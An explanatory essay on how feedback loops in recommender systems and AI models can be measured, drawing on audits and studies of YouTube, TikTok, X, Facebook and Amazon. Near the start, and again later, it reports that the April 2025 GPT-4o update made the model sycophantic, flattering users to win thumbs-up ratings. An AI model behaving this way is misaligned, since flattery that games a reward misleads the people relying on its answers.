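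People often cite the GPT-4o update that OpenAI released in ChatGPT on 25 April 2025. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI wrote in *Expanding on sycophancy* that the update had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which sometimes favour agreeable answers. The company believed that the update's changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. Yet tests before release had generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the model in A/B tests seemed to like it.

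This case is weaker support for the premise than it appears. People quoted in *GPT 4o sycophancy post mortem* pointed out that OpenAI had no test for sycophancy before deployment. A suitable test might well have caught the problem, because the model was already flattering people on the day of release and feedback did not need to build up first.

Someone who knew the urn's rules exactly could work out in advance that the patrols might become very lopsided, but not which district would get the extra patrols, because that depends on where the first few crimes happen to be found. So "cannot predict" is too strong. Testers can sometimes predict the range of a loop's possible effects, but someone has to measure what it has done in a particular city.

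### When a metric becomes a target

Another problem with measurement is Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one once people make it a target. A thumbs-up is a fairly good sign that an answer helped, but it became less reliable once OpenAI trained a model to earn more thumbs-ups, because flattery earns them too. If a regulator published a score for "societal benefit", companies would likely look for the easiest way to raise it, whether or not society benefited.

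Milli and colleagues' re-ranked feed shows how this could happen without anyone cheating. The feed would have scored better than Twitter's on a count of all hostile political tweets. But readers would still have seen about as much hostility towards the other side as before, the kind most likely to worry someone who cares about polarization. When the researchers instead used hostility to break ties between equally wanted tweets, hostile content fell sharply without the feed becoming more one-sided.

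People also pay less attention to whatever a target leaves out. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) gives the example of social bias in language models. Developers can easily train a model not to make openly harmful statements about a group, but subtler biases in how the model describes people remain and are harder to study.

Goodhart's law works through rewards, however, so a measure that carries no reward is much safer. A regulator can keep some measures back as checks, change them from year to year, and have outsiders survey people the company can't choose. Gaming would show up as a gap between the published score and the hidden checks, though companies would probably still learn to anticipate some checks. The alternative is to leave engagement as the only target, which companies already optimise as hard as they can.

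### Acting before the evidence is in

Government Transformation's *AI Safety Report warns governments risk falling behind accelerating capabilities* describes an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers, who may let people come to harm if they act too slowly but may write bad rules if they act without understanding the technology. The conclusion that feedback loops must be measured raises this dilemma, because it seems to imply that governments should wait for results.

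The tobacco industry benefited from delay. According to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), manufacturers in 1954 paid for public statements that stressed uncertainty while privately funding research that confirmed the link between tobacco and ill health. American regulators first required a warning on cigarette packets in 1966. Companies today can also use calls for more research to delay regulation, and this is especially useful to a company that controls the data.

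Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive rules, which limit what a company may do, from process rules, which limit how it may do it. A ban on a food ingredient is substantive, while a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. Thin evidence can be a fair reason to postpone a ban, but it is a reason to introduce labels sooner, because labels produce evidence. Of the seven jurisdictions the researchers compared in February 2025, only the European Union required developers to monitor their AI systems after release and report on their effects.

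Some harms justify stronger action before they are proven. In a *Science* report summarised by the University of Cambridge, Amy Orben and J. Nathan Matias propose a "minimum viable evidence" standard. Panels of experts or members of the public would decide how much evidence of harm is enough to start testing remedies, and researchers would keep studying the harm during the tests. The panel would require less evidence if a company obstructed independent research, which is a clever way to remove the advantage of hiding data.

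Policies can also do harm. Lloyd-Hurwitz and Przybylski, in a chapter that UDLAP's *Translating Scientific Evidence into Effective Policies for Health and Technology* summarises, warn that overly restrictive policies can reduce the benefits people get from digital platforms, and that policies built on poor data can be misguided.

Rough numbers can help decide what to do while a trial is running. Suppose there is a 30% chance that late-night notifications do 10 points of harm a month, and that switching them off would lose users 1 point a month in convenience. The expected harm is 3 points a month, so it is better to switch them off during the trial, even though they are probably harmless. If users would lose 5 points a month, it would be better to leave them on until the results came in. In both cases, if the trial is cheap, it is worth running because its result could change what happens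 afterwards.

Feedback is another reason to act early. Adding one ball to an urn with one ball of each colour moves the patrol share by about 17 percentage points, but adding one to an urn with 500 of each moves it by only about a twentieth of a point. If a department waited for a thousand recorded crimes before correcting its method, the correction would take effect much more slowly.

A government could ban personalised ranking without measuring anything, but it would need measurements to know whether the ban left people better off. In Milli and colleagues' study, the chronological feed was less hostile, but people valued its tweets slightly less overall. The claim that feedback loops must be measured is therefore too strong if it means that nobody may act first, but it is more defensible if it means that measurement is needed to know whether an action worked.

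### Results that a company can ignore

The last premise has two parts, and measurement can reveal a harm without changing any decision. In 2020 Meta worked with the survey firm Nielsen on Project Mercury, a study in which people stopped using Facebook for a week. Participants felt less depressed, anxious and lonely, according to internal documents cited in a court filing that The National describes in *Meta buried 'causal' evidence of social media harm, US court filings allege* (2025). Lawyers for school districts suing Meta allege in the filing that the company then called off further work and never published the results.

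Meta says it stopped the study because the method was flawed. Fast Company reports that a Meta spokesman cited "expectation effects", meaning that people who believe Facebook is bad for them may feel better because they know they have quit. This is a real weakness in any study of this kind, since participants always know whether they have quit, but it would also have been a good reason to run a better study.

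Companies sometimes respond to bad news without being forced to. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* announced that the company was rolling back an update that had made the model sycophantic, when 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. But the sycophancy had embarrassed OpenAI in public, and the company could remove it by going back to an earlier model. A company has much less reason to act on a private finding if doing so would reduce engagement.

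Legal pressure can give a company a reason to change. In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay up to $17.1 billion to settle claims by 52 attorneys general over harm to teenagers, according to Bansal and Hendrix (2026) in *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*. The company denied the allegations and admitted no wrongdoing. The changes it agreed to include a two-hour daily limit for users under 18 and the option of a feed that no algorithm personalises, according to Smalley (2026) in *Meta pledges to overhaul kids’ safety protections, pay $17 billion*. The states had accused Meta of hiding findings that its apps were addictive, so research probably contributed to the settlement. How much it contributed is hard to say, because Meta had also just lost similar cases in New Mexico and Los Angeles.

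The settlement also provides for outside measurement by an independent auditor, who will have access to Meta's staff, systems and raw data and can take concerns directly to a committee of the states. If the auditor finds a material weakness, Meta must draw up a plan to correct it, but the auditor's other recommendations are not binding. Jeff Allen of the non-profit Integrity Institute told Bansal and Hendrix that the states will apparently have to keep the audit reports confidential, in which case parents and most researchers are unlikely to see the data.

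## What it means to attribute a change to feedback

Suppose Marta's answer about the chance of a crash rises from 20 to 30 over a month, and somebody asks how much of the rise the video site caused. This question has at least three versions, each comparing what happened with a different alternative.

The exposure effect is the change a system causes in one person through what it shows them, with everyone else's situation unchanged. For Marta, this means comparing what happens to her when her homepage shows five collapse videos with what would happen if it showed two, while her friends, the news and the rest of the site stayed the same.

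The whole-system effect is the difference between a society in which everyone is subject to the site and one in which nobody is. In the second society, Marta's brother hasn't watched the videos either, nobody has made videos to get views on the site, and people spend their evenings doing something else.

The effect of feedback is the part of the change that would be absent if the site did not adapt to the behaviour it influenced. Here, the comparison is with the same site if it kept showing Marta two collapse videos no matter what she watched.

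These effects can differ greatly in size. A site that showed everybody the same twenty alarming videos every night might frighten a whole country, but none of the fear would come from feedback, because what people watched would not change what the site showed them. An experiment that hides collapse videos from a few thousand people estimates only the exposure effect, though people often cite such experiments as evidence about the other two effects.

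### Switching off the adaptation

Weng, Mauro and colleagues (2026), in *Recommendation Feedback Loops Shape Urban Income Segregation and Venue Visitation*, give an unusually exact counterfactual for feedback. They simulated residents of four American metropolitan areas who sometimes let an algorithm suggest where to eat. In one version, the algorithm retrains every week on the previous four months of visits, including those it suggested. In the other, the same algorithm trains only once, on real visits. After about three years of retraining, at least a fifth of the food venues had no simulated visitors left, and retraining accounted for more than half of this loss. The rest also occurred without retraining, so feedback can't explain it.

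This comparison is harder to make on a real site. A model frozen in March has no data on videos uploaded in April, so if viewing fell in April, we couldn't tell whether the missing feedback or the outdated model was the cause. One remedy is to keep training the model, but only on data from a few users who get random recommendations. Krauth, Wang and Jordan (2022), in *Breaking Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems with Causal Inference*, point out that random recommendations don't depend on past behaviour, though they are too poor to give to everyone. The experimenters would also have to hide Marta's recent watches from the model, since it can adapt to those without retraining.

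Freezing the site today is also different from never having let it adapt. Bak-Coleman and colleagues imagine long-time users of the language app Duolingo giving it up for a week. They would still speak the language, but that wouldn't mean the app had taught them nothing. Marta, too, might stay worried for months after her page stopped adapting.

### A loop in two equations

A small model shows how the parts of a loop combine. Suppose a bank fails, and the news alone would raise Marta's answer by *u* points. The site reacts to her new behaviour by adding *k* collapse videos to her page for every point her answer has risen, and each extra video raises her answer by another *m* points. Once everything has settled:

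rise in her answer = *u* + *m* × extra videos

extra videos = *k* × rise in her answer

Putting the second line into the first gives

rise in her answer = *u* / (1 − *km*)

The product *km* is the strength of one round of the loop. A shock of 1 point produces a rise of 1 point, then a further *km*, then (*km*)², and so on. The formula is the sum of this series.

| Strength of the loop (*km*) | Shock alone | After one round | After two rounds | Final rise |
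|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 1.20 | 1.24 | 1.25 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.50 | 1.75 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 1.80 | 2.44 | 5 |

If *km* is 1 or more, the rise never levels off in the model, though a real homepage would run out of places for collapse videos. If *km* is negative, perhaps because Marta gets sick of the topic, the loop reduces the shock's effect.

A study that stopped after two rounds would measure 99% of the final rise in the weak loop but just under half in the strong one. Short studies therefore make strong loops look much weaker than they are. The strong loop needs 13 rounds to reach 95% of its final size. That takes about two weeks if each round lasts a day, but more than six years for a chatbot that changes only when its developer releases a retrained model twice a year.

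Researchers can estimate *k* with an audit, which tests how a system's output changes with the behaviour it receives. They can estimate *m* with an experiment that changes what people see and then asks them what they think. Multiplying the two results makes sense only if the units match. Suppose an audit finds that each extra watch adds 0.5 collapse videos to the next page, and an experiment finds that each extra video on the page raises people's answers by 2 points. The product is 1 point per watch. To turn this into a loop strength, researchers must also measure how many more collapse videos people watch when their answers rise by a point. If that is 0.2, then *km* = 0.2 × 0.5 × 2 = 0.2. The audit and the experiment should also cover similar people and the same length of round.

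Small errors in estimating *km* matter far more when the loop is strong. If *km* is 0.2, give or take 0.1, the final rise is between 1.11 and 1.43 times the shock. If *km* is 0.8, give or take 0.1, the final rise is between 3.3 and 10 times the shock. Strong loops are the most worrying, and their total effect is also the hardest to estimate from their parts.

The model also shows why we can't split the rise into a part caused by the shock and a part caused by feedback. With *km* = 0.8, a shock of 1 leads to a rise of 5. Without feedback the rise would have been 1, so feedback made a difference of 4. Without the bank failure there would have been no rise, so the shock made a difference of 5. These differences add up to 9, so they can't be shares of the 5, just as a field's area can't be divided into a part due to its length and a part due to its width. We can still say that 80% of the rise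 would not have happened without feedback, but not that the bank failure was responsible for only the other 20%.

Real loops are more complicated than this model, which includes only Marta and so leaves out the whole-system effect. In *The Dynamics of Recommender Systems* (2022), Krauth lists feedback as one of four difficulties in understanding recommenders. Another is that creators change what they make to get more exposure, which would alter both *k* and *m* over time.

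### A reminder to go to bed

*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) reports a randomised experiment in which a short-video platform seems to have accidentally started a feedback loop. The platform wanted people to sleep more, so for a week, between 1 and 5 a.m., it raised the ranking scores of videos in which celebrities encouraged viewers to rest. Late-night use among the treated users rose by 14.75% and their overall use by 2.18%, and use stayed higher for weeks after the boost ended.

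Luo and colleagues think the recommender had been showing some users less celebrity content than they wanted. Because it rarely showed them this content, it collected little data that could correct the error. The reminders supplied that data, and afterwards the recommender gave more weight to related videos.

Random assignment makes this good evidence that the campaign increased use. It is less direct evidence of feedback, because habits can also outlast a campaign. Someone who got used to staying up until three might have kept doing so even if the recommender had learned nothing. Luo and colleagues found that the mix of videos in treated users' feeds had changed, which fits their explanation. A direct test would need four groups, so that users with and without the boost could be compared both when the recommender learns from the campaign week and when it doesn't. If the boost raised use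 three weeks later by 2% with learning and 0.5% without it, feedback would account for 1.5 percentage points of the increase.

### Other reasons for the same change

Most evidence about recommenders comes from logs rather than experiments, and many things besides feedback can produce the same pattern in a log. One is prior taste. *Incremental Recommendation via Causal Models* (2026) gives the example of a fan who checks a musician's new releases every week. If a streaming service recommends the new album and the fan plays it, the log records a success, but the fan would have played it anyway. Services can find out how common this is by withholding the recommendation from a randomly chosen group of users, called a holdout group.

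People also choose which systems to use and how to set them up. If users who switch off a site's personalisation are later calmer than those who don't, they may have been calmer to begin with, or they may have switched it off when they were unusually upset and would have calmed down anyway. *Causal Inference Struggles with Agency on Online Platforms* (2021) describes this as a catch-22. Companies give users such controls partly because no model can adequately capture what each person wants, but an observational comparison of the two groups usually needs such a model.

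Outside events, like the bank failure, can change viewing and beliefs at the same time, and so can other changes to the product. Engineers rarely leave a product alone for a year after changing it, and a single update can combine several changes, as did the one that made ChatGPT sycophantic in April 2025.

Algorithmic confounding differs from these rival explanations because the feedback loop itself produces it. The term comes from *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2017), whose simulations suggest that it can make users more alike without making them better off. A model would be confounded in this way if it treated Marta's increase from one collapse video to three as a measure of her taste, because the share she watched of the collapse videos on her page rose only from 50% to 60%.

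The same error can bias a company's tests. Suppose engineers compare two recommenders by how well each predicts last month's clicks. Users could click only on what last month's recommender and the rest of the site showed them. A new recommender therefore gets no credit for suggesting a better item that users were never shown. Chaney and colleagues warn that such tests favour recommenders similar to the one that generated the data.

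### Gloves, hats and sudden crowds

Outsiders usually can't run experiments on a platform, but sometimes an event can partly substitute for one. In *Estimating the Causal Impact of Recommendation Systems from Observational Data*, Sharma, Hofman and Watts (2015) asked how many visits Amazon's recommendations caused. Clicks on recommendations accounted for roughly 30% of visits to the product pages they studied. But someone looking at winter gloves who clicks on a recommended hat might have searched for a hat anyway. Sharma and colleagues call a click like this a convenience click, as opposed to a causal one.

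Their method looks for products whose page visits suddenly jump. Suppose the gloves normally get 100 visitors a day, of whom 12 click through to the hat. One day a television programme mentions the gloves, and 600 people visit the page, of whom 27 click through. The number of people who go directly to the hat's page stays the same, so demand for the hat probably hasn't changed. The extra 500 visitors produce 15 extra clicks, a rate of 3%. Applying that rate to the usual 100 visitors gives 3 causal clicks, which leaves 9 of the usual 12 as convenience clicks.

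Sharma and colleagues analyzed nine months of browsing records from 2.1 million people who had installed a Microsoft toolbar. They found 4,774 days on which a product's traffic jumped at least fivefold, and dropped cases in which direct visits to a recommended product had varied by more than 30% of the jump. From the remaining 4,314 cases, they estimated a causal click rate of about 3%, and that only about a quarter of clicks on recommendations were causal.

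The method assumes that steady direct traffic means steady demand. This can fail when the event raises interest in both products. For instance, when the author George Saunders promoted one book on a television show, viewers may have wanted his others too. Checking direct traffic should catch many such cases, but it would miss people who became interested in a second book and happened to reach it through the recommendation. The estimate is also specific to the kind of people who arrive in sudden crowds and to the products that attract them, which were more often e-books.

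Sharma and colleagues expect that even a quarter overstates the whole-system effect on visits, because shoppers would learn to search more if Amazon removed every recommendation. A quarter of 30% is about 8% of visits, close to the 5–9% increase in page views that Belluf and colleagues found when they randomly gave recommendations to some users of a Latin American shopping site. A method that uses only one day's crowd can't detect the separate effect of feedback. Clicks that a recommendation causes today may lead to purchases that strengthen the link between gloves and hats in Amazon's data.

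### Correcting the training data

Krauth and colleagues try to remove algorithmic confounding from the data a recommender learns from. They treat the feedback loop as a sequence in which this week's recommendations affect this week's ratings, the ratings change the model's predictions, and the predictions determine next week's recommendations. In this sequence, past behaviour affects the next recommendations only through the predictions, so adjusting for the predictions is enough to break the loop.

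The adjustment changes how much each rating counts in training. Suppose a site shows a collapse video to 90% of the people it expects to like it and to 10% of everyone else. In a simple version of the adjustment, a rating from the second group would count nine times as much as one from the first, because it represents many more people who never saw the video. Ensign and colleagues used the same logic when they discarded most of the crime records from heavily patrolled districts.

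This works only if nothing else influences both the recommendations and the ratings. If an editor puts collapse videos on everyone's homepage after a bank failure, the predictions no longer explain who saw what. Krauth and colleagues tested the method only in simulations, and outsiders rarely have access to a company's predictions. The method is designed to recover people's preferences from distorted data, so it could give a better estimate of Marta's taste without showing whether the site had changed it.

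### News on Facebook, 2021–2024

Another approach is to compare a series that a change should have affected with one it should not have affected. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (Talaga, Wertz and colleagues, 2025) does this for the period when Facebook reduced the amount of news in people's feeds. Meta, Facebook's owner, announced tests of the policy in February 2021, had applied it worldwide by July 2022 and announced its end in January 2025.

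Talaga and colleagues collected 5.2 million posts by 40 American news organisations and about 400,000 posts by 21 other pages, including Walmart, Netflix and the NFL. They could not see how many people Facebook showed each post to, so they used reactions, such as likes, as a proxy. Between 2021 and 2024, average reactions to news posts fell by about 78%, while reactions to the other pages' posts rose by 78%.

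The comparison assumes that without the policy the two series would have moved in proportion. They had done so fairly closely before 2021, apart from surges in reactions to news around presidential elections. Talaga and colleagues also checked rival explanations and found that news organisations had not cut back on posting, the number of American Facebook users had stayed about the same, and visits to news websites and news sharing on other platforms had not fallen in parallel.

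This is a strong case that the policy greatly reduced reactions to news, but the size of the effect is less certain. Taken literally, the comparison implies a fall of about 88%, because news kept 22% of its reactions while the other pages rose to 178% of theirs. But when Facebook removed news from the feed, it had to show something else in its place, which may explain part of the rise for Netflix and the NFL. If so, the policy also affected the comparison pages, and 88% is too high.

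The timing of particular drops is also weaker evidence than it looks. Talaga and colleagues searched the series for abrupt shifts and matched them to nearby events, but they had found 399 policy announcements by the company over about nine years, roughly one every eight days, so almost any shift would fall close to one. The argument therefore depends on the major announcements and on the comparison with other pages. The recovery is ambiguous too. Average reactions rose from 633 to 1,193 per post after a shift that Talaga and colleagues date to December 2024, a month after a presidential election and a month before Meta announced the end of the policy.

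Even a perfect estimate would not isolate feedback. When Facebook lowered the ranking of news, people reacted to it less, and a recommender that learns from reactions would then have ranked it even lower. The 78% fall combines the effect of the engineers' decision with any further fall caused by feedback. Separating them would require a feed in which Facebook had made the same change but had stopped the model from learning from the reactions that followed.

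### Narayanan's objection

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan has argued that such questions have no answer. *Studying the societal impact of recommender systems using simulation*, a 2021 post he co-wrote with Lucherini, Sun and colleagues, summarises his argument about filter bubbles. He argues that the question is causal but nobody can answer it, because "the entire system evolves as one unit" over a long time, so researchers study a snapshot and ignore feedback. The post gives the example of a study by Bakshy and colleagues, who found that Facebook's feed algorithm narrowed people's news only a little compared with their own choices. But Facebook may already have spent years influencing those choices, including which friends and pages people followed.

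We can state the objection precisely with the linear model. Suppose we see Marta's answer rise by 5 points while her page fills with collapse videos, and we know the site adds videos in strict proportion to her answer. A shock of 5 points and a feed with no influence on her would produce these records, but so would a shock of 1 point and a loop with *km* = 0.8. If the two series always move together, we can't distinguish these explanations by watching for longer.

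*Causal Inference out of Control* (Cheng, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) points out in reply that the two series don't always move together. Recommendations depend partly on what a person watches now and partly on what the site recommended before. Imagine two viewers who each watch three collapse videos this week. The first watched many more last week, after a bank failed in her town, so the site is still recommending more of them to her. The two viewers have the same current behaviour but different recommendations. If the first watches more collapse videos than the second next week, we can attribute the difference to the recommendations.

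Cheng and colleagues prove when this kind of comparison works. In general, outside shocks must affect viewing in two successive periods. If all the relationships are linear, one shock can be enough, provided the auditor has records covering at least two periods. The platform must also respond to changes in viewing, but it doesn't have to randomise anything.

The proof assumes that the distant past affects the future only through what people watch now and what the site recommends now. If the bank failure left the first viewer with a lasting worry that didn't show in this week's viewing, we would wrongly attribute her later viewing to the site. Accounting for more of the past leaves fewer comparisons. When Cheng and colleagues tried their approach on avocado prices and sales, every case had a comparison when they accounted for one past period, but about a quarter had none at the higher price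 when they accounted for nine.

The proof also assumes many independent records, and Narayanan's objection still applies to that assumption. The records of two viewers in different towns may be nearly independent over a fortnight, but over ten years the viewers will have read each other's posts and watched creators who were responding to both of them, so their records are no longer independent. Cheng and colleagues' method can therefore recover the short-run influence of recommendations on viewing, but not what politics would be like if Facebook had never existed.

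Narayanan later took a similar position in a 2025 review with Bak-Coleman and colleagues. They say we can't answer whether the world would be better off without social media. But they think that a specific change to a platform's design has a coherent counterfactual, and that researchers can study it by combining experiments, observational data and models. One such change is to stop a feed from adapting to its users. A company could do this for a year in twenty randomly chosen cities and compare them with twenty others. The result would apply only to that feed in that year, and it would probably understate the effect of feedback, because people in the twenty cities would still see posts by creators whose audiences elsewhere had the adapting feed.

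## Audits of what a system shows, and to whom

An audit is a structured test, usually by outsiders, of what a deployed system outputs and to whom. The auditors control or record what goes into the system, such as searches and likes, and then record what comes out. Outsiders can do this by opening an account, though they can't stop a platform's feed from adapting across whole cities.

*Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* (Pecher, Tuna and colleagues, 2026) cites a more ambitious definition, in which an audit assesses an algorithm's "negative impact on the rights and interests of stakeholders". Their own audit only counted the videos TikTok recommended to accounts run by software, so it could not measure harm to users.

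A compliance audit checks whether a company has met its legal obligations. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms to undergo independent compliance audits. If a law required Marta's video site to offer a feed without personalisation, the auditor would check that the option existed and worked, but the site could pass even if it filled both feeds with videos about financial collapse.

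To find harm or benefit, researchers have to measure something about people. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* describes experiments in which participants watched up to five political videos, choosing each new one from four recommendations. For some participants, most recommendations shared the slant of the last video they had watched. For others, the four were evenly split. As the title indicates, the slanted recommendations did little to polarize people in the short term. An audit of outputs would have correctly found a filter bubble in the slanted version, but it would not have measured the effect on people.

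### Scripted accounts and real users

The cheapest way to audit a feed is to write software that behaves like a user, known as a bot or sock puppet. *From institutional journalism to political extremes* (2026) ran 180 sessions a day on YouTube's French news section from 17 January to 10 April 2022, the day of the first round of the presidential election. In each session, a bot with no viewing history opened a random news video, let autoplay choose the next four, and recorded twenty recommendations at every step. This tests what YouTube shows a newcomer, but not how it adapts to someone over time.

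Auditors can test adaptation by giving each account a history. Pecher and colleagues created 68 TikTok accounts to simulate users interested in the flat Earth, vaccines, climate change or American politics, most with a fixed stance. They used a language model to judge from each video's description and transcript whether it suited the account. The account then watched, liked and bookmarked suitable videos and skipped the rest. Over 9 to 15 days, TikTok personalised the feeds much more strongly for cooking, the neutral comparison, than for the flat Earth, vaccines or climate change.

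This method tests the link from engagement to what the system shows. It assumes that the script behaves like a person, but few people bookmark every video they agree with, and a script's history looks less like a real user's the longer it runs. In a report for the British regulator Ofcom, *Evaluating recommender systems in relation to the dissemination of illegal and harmful content*, Pattrn Analytics & Intelligence (2023) judged scripted accounts most useful for studying a user's first 10 to 20 interactions.

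Scripted accounts also can't show how retraining changes a feed, only how the feed responds to recent watches. Akpinar, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Counterfactual Metrics for Auditing Black-Box Recommender Systems for Ethical Concerns*, point out that a recommendation depends on the algorithm, the user's own history and the training data from everyone else. An auditor can change one account's history, but can't change the behaviour of millions of other users and have YouTube retrain its model on the result.

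Auditors can isolate the effect of a trait by running paired accounts that differ only in that trait. *YouTube's recommendation algorithm is left-leaning in the United States* used 360 bots, all registered as men aged 30 to 40, and varied their political viewing. *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections* (Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues, 2026) compared accounts that had first watched up to 400 Democratic or Republican videos. In 323 week-long runs, the Republican accounts received about 11.5% more content favouring their own side than the Democratic accounts did. The Democratic accounts received about 7.5% more content favouring the other side than the Republican accounts did, and most of it attacked Democrats.

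Comparing paired accounts is valid only if they don't differ in other ways, such as location or time of day. Concluding that TikTok favours Republicans requires further assumptions, including that the two sets of starting videos were equally strong signals and that creators on both sides had made equally appealing videos. Ibrahim and colleagues found that likes, views and other visible measures of popularity did not explain the gap, but they say they can't determine its cause. They could classify only the videos with transcripts, about a quarter of the recommendations.

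Browser logs record which pages real people visit, usually people whom a market research company has recruited to a panel. The logs show engagement over months, on a platform and elsewhere, so researchers can check whether someone who watches extreme videos on YouTube also visits extreme websites. But ordinary logs leave out the recommendations people ignored, so researchers can't use them to test how the system responds to engagement. Researchers who use these logs also assume that panel members resemble other users and browse as they normally would.

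Users can fill that gap by donating data. Some install a browser extension that copies their feed, as participants did in Milli and colleagues' study of Twitter. Others download the records a platform holds about them and pass them on. Donated data can cover both what people saw and what they did about it, and a survey can add what they thought. Together, the data and survey can describe all three links in the loop, but showing cause still requires a suitable comparison. The method also assumes that donors resemble everyone else, but the heaviest viewers of extreme videos are rare and unlikely to volunteer.

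### Following the recommendations on YouTube

Akpinar and colleagues imagine an Instagram user who watches only dog videos, even when the app suggests other things. This person's feed will be full of dogs, but we can't tell from the feed alone whether the algorithm narrowed it or the user did.

Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023) found a way to separate the two in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*. They took 125 viewing histories, each 120 videos long, from a browsing panel of 87,988 Americans. Mostly centrist viewers supplied 32 of the histories, and people who watched a lot of far-right news supplied the other 93.

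For each history, four bots logged in to separate accounts and watched the same first 60 videos, so that YouTube had the same evidence about each of them. Then they behaved differently. One bot continued with the 60 videos the real person had watched next. Another always clicked the top recommendation in the sidebar. The other two picked at random, one from the top 30 sidebar recommendations and one from the top 15 on the homepage. The researchers repeated most of these comparisons, which gave them 1,304 runs. They scored each video by the political slant of its channel and calculated

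preference = slant of the person's videos − slant of the videos a recommendation-following bot watched

On average, the bots that followed the algorithm watched less partisan videos than the people did. If the algorithm were pulling people to the far right, the bots should have ended up further right. The difference was small for centrists and grew with the amount of far-right material in the viewing history. Each additional far-right video among the first 60 widened the gap between the person and the bot that clicked the top recommendation by about 0.003 points. Twenty more would widen it by about 0.06, which is large given the scale's standard deviation of 0.08.

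A second experiment measured how quickly YouTube's recommendations adjust when a user's viewing changes. Bots watched 30 videos from a far-right viewing history and then switched to videos from a centrist's. Far-right videos practically disappeared from the sidebar within 30 to 40 videos of the switch, though a few remained on the homepage after 90. When the bots had watched 120 far-right videos first, the homepage took longer to adjust, but the sidebar did not.

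Hosseinmardi and colleagues conclude that people's viewing on YouTube mostly reflects their own preferences, at least since the company changed its algorithm in 2019. Their study is good evidence against the idea that YouTube pushes passive viewers towards the far right. But it compares people who choose what to watch with bots that don't, rather than comparing YouTube with a site that has no recommender.

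A recommender can show a user a smaller share of videos on a topic than she chooses to watch, and still lead her to watch more of them than she otherwise would. Suppose five of the twenty videos on Marta's homepage are about financial collapse, and so are three of the five she watches from it. A bot picking at random from the same page would watch collapse videos 25% of the time, compared with her 60%. The recommender would therefore seem to moderate her viewing, even though she might have watched collapse videos only 10% of the time if the site had just a search box.

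The "preference" in the formula may also include some of the algorithm's past influence, because the panel's viewing histories came from people who had been using YouTube with its recommendations on. The bots also compressed several months of viewing into two or three days, and the panel covered only desktop computers.

Later audits had mixed results. *Investigating Algorithmic Bias in YouTube Shorts* (2025) started from videos about the South China Sea and Taiwan's election. The recommendations lost most of their connection to the topic after one step and drifted towards entertainment, which also suggests that YouTube doesn't pull viewers deeper into politics. On TikTok, Ibrahim and colleagues found that new accounts on both political sides received more content matching their politics as the 2024 election approached. A year later, Pecher and colleagues found that the feeds of accounts set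 up to show an interest in American politics drifted towards left-leaning videos, possibly because of events in the United States. The result from the counterfactual bots is therefore best read as a finding about YouTube in early 2023.

### Amplified compared with what?

In *Making Amplification Measurable*, Stray, Thorburn and Bengani (2023) define algorithmic amplification as the difference in how widely content is distributed between one algorithm and another, with users' behaviour held constant. They recommend counting how often people see the content rather than how often they like it, because users have more control over their likes than over what appears in their feeds.

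The size of the result depends on the other algorithm, or baseline. Suppose again that Marta's page has five collapse videos out of twenty, in a week when a bank has failed:

| Baseline page | Collapse videos out of 20 | Current page relative to baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Random selection from the whole site | 0.1 on average | 50 times as many |
| Newest videos from her subscriptions | 2 | 2.5 times as many |
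| Last year's algorithm | 5 | The same number |
| The most-watched videos that day | 10 | Half as many |

Depending on the baseline, a critic could truthfully report that the site amplifies collapse videos fiftyfold, and the company that it halves their reach. No baseline is neutral, because nobody can say how many people ought to see a video. The most sensible baseline is an alternative that someone is actually considering. If a regulator wants sites to offer a chronological feed, for example, the relevant figure is 2.5.

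Even a chronological feed may reflect the feedback loop. Marta subscribed to a channel about gold because the site had recommended collapse videos to her. If one of the two collapse videos in her subscription feed comes from that channel, the feed would have held only one without the earlier recommendations. Amplification measured against that baseline would be fivefold.

Holding behaviour constant also means that estimates of amplification leave out the effects of feedback. Stray and colleagues note that users in some experiments took three to six months to adapt to a new algorithm, and creators adapt too. When Facebook made sensational posts about health and politics less visible, some publishers posted more sensational stories about crime. An estimate of amplification should therefore state the period it covers.

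### Replies on X

*Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) tested whether X promotes posts that express the values its users say they hold. In August 2026 the news site 404 Media covered the study in *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (Gault, 2026). The article reported that X learns what users hate and shows them more of it, although the study did not measure rage.

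Epstein and colleagues recruited 715 American users of X in September and October 2024. They answered a questionnaire about 19 basic values, such as tradition and caring for others, and installed an extension that collected their feeds. A language model scored the values in each post. The baseline was the posts from accounts each person followed, and amplification meant that X was more likely to promote some of these posts to the "For You" page. The study therefore doesn't measure amplification of posts by strangers that X adds to that page. Milli and colleagues used a chronological baseline, so the two studies' estimates aren't directly comparable.

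The researchers then compared each person's ranking of the values with how strongly each value appeared in the posts, and with how much X amplified it. A correlation of 1 would mean the two rankings were identical, and −1 would mean they were reversed. For posts from followed accounts, the average correlation was 0.30, so people tended to follow accounts that shared their values. For amplification, it was −0.15 overall, a weak tendency to promote the values people cared about less, with −0.23 for Democrats and −0.04 for Republicans. A replication also found a negative correlation for Democrats (−0.20) but a slightly positive one for Republicans (0.04).

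Epstein and colleagues suggest that a feedback loop explains the gap. Democrats tended to like and repost posts that matched their values, but the posts they replied to matched those values slightly less than chance would predict (a correlation of −0.07). Replies were only 6.8% of engagement, but X's ranking has given them far more weight than likes. If a Democrat replies to argue with a post, X may treat the reply as a sign of interest and show her more posts like it.

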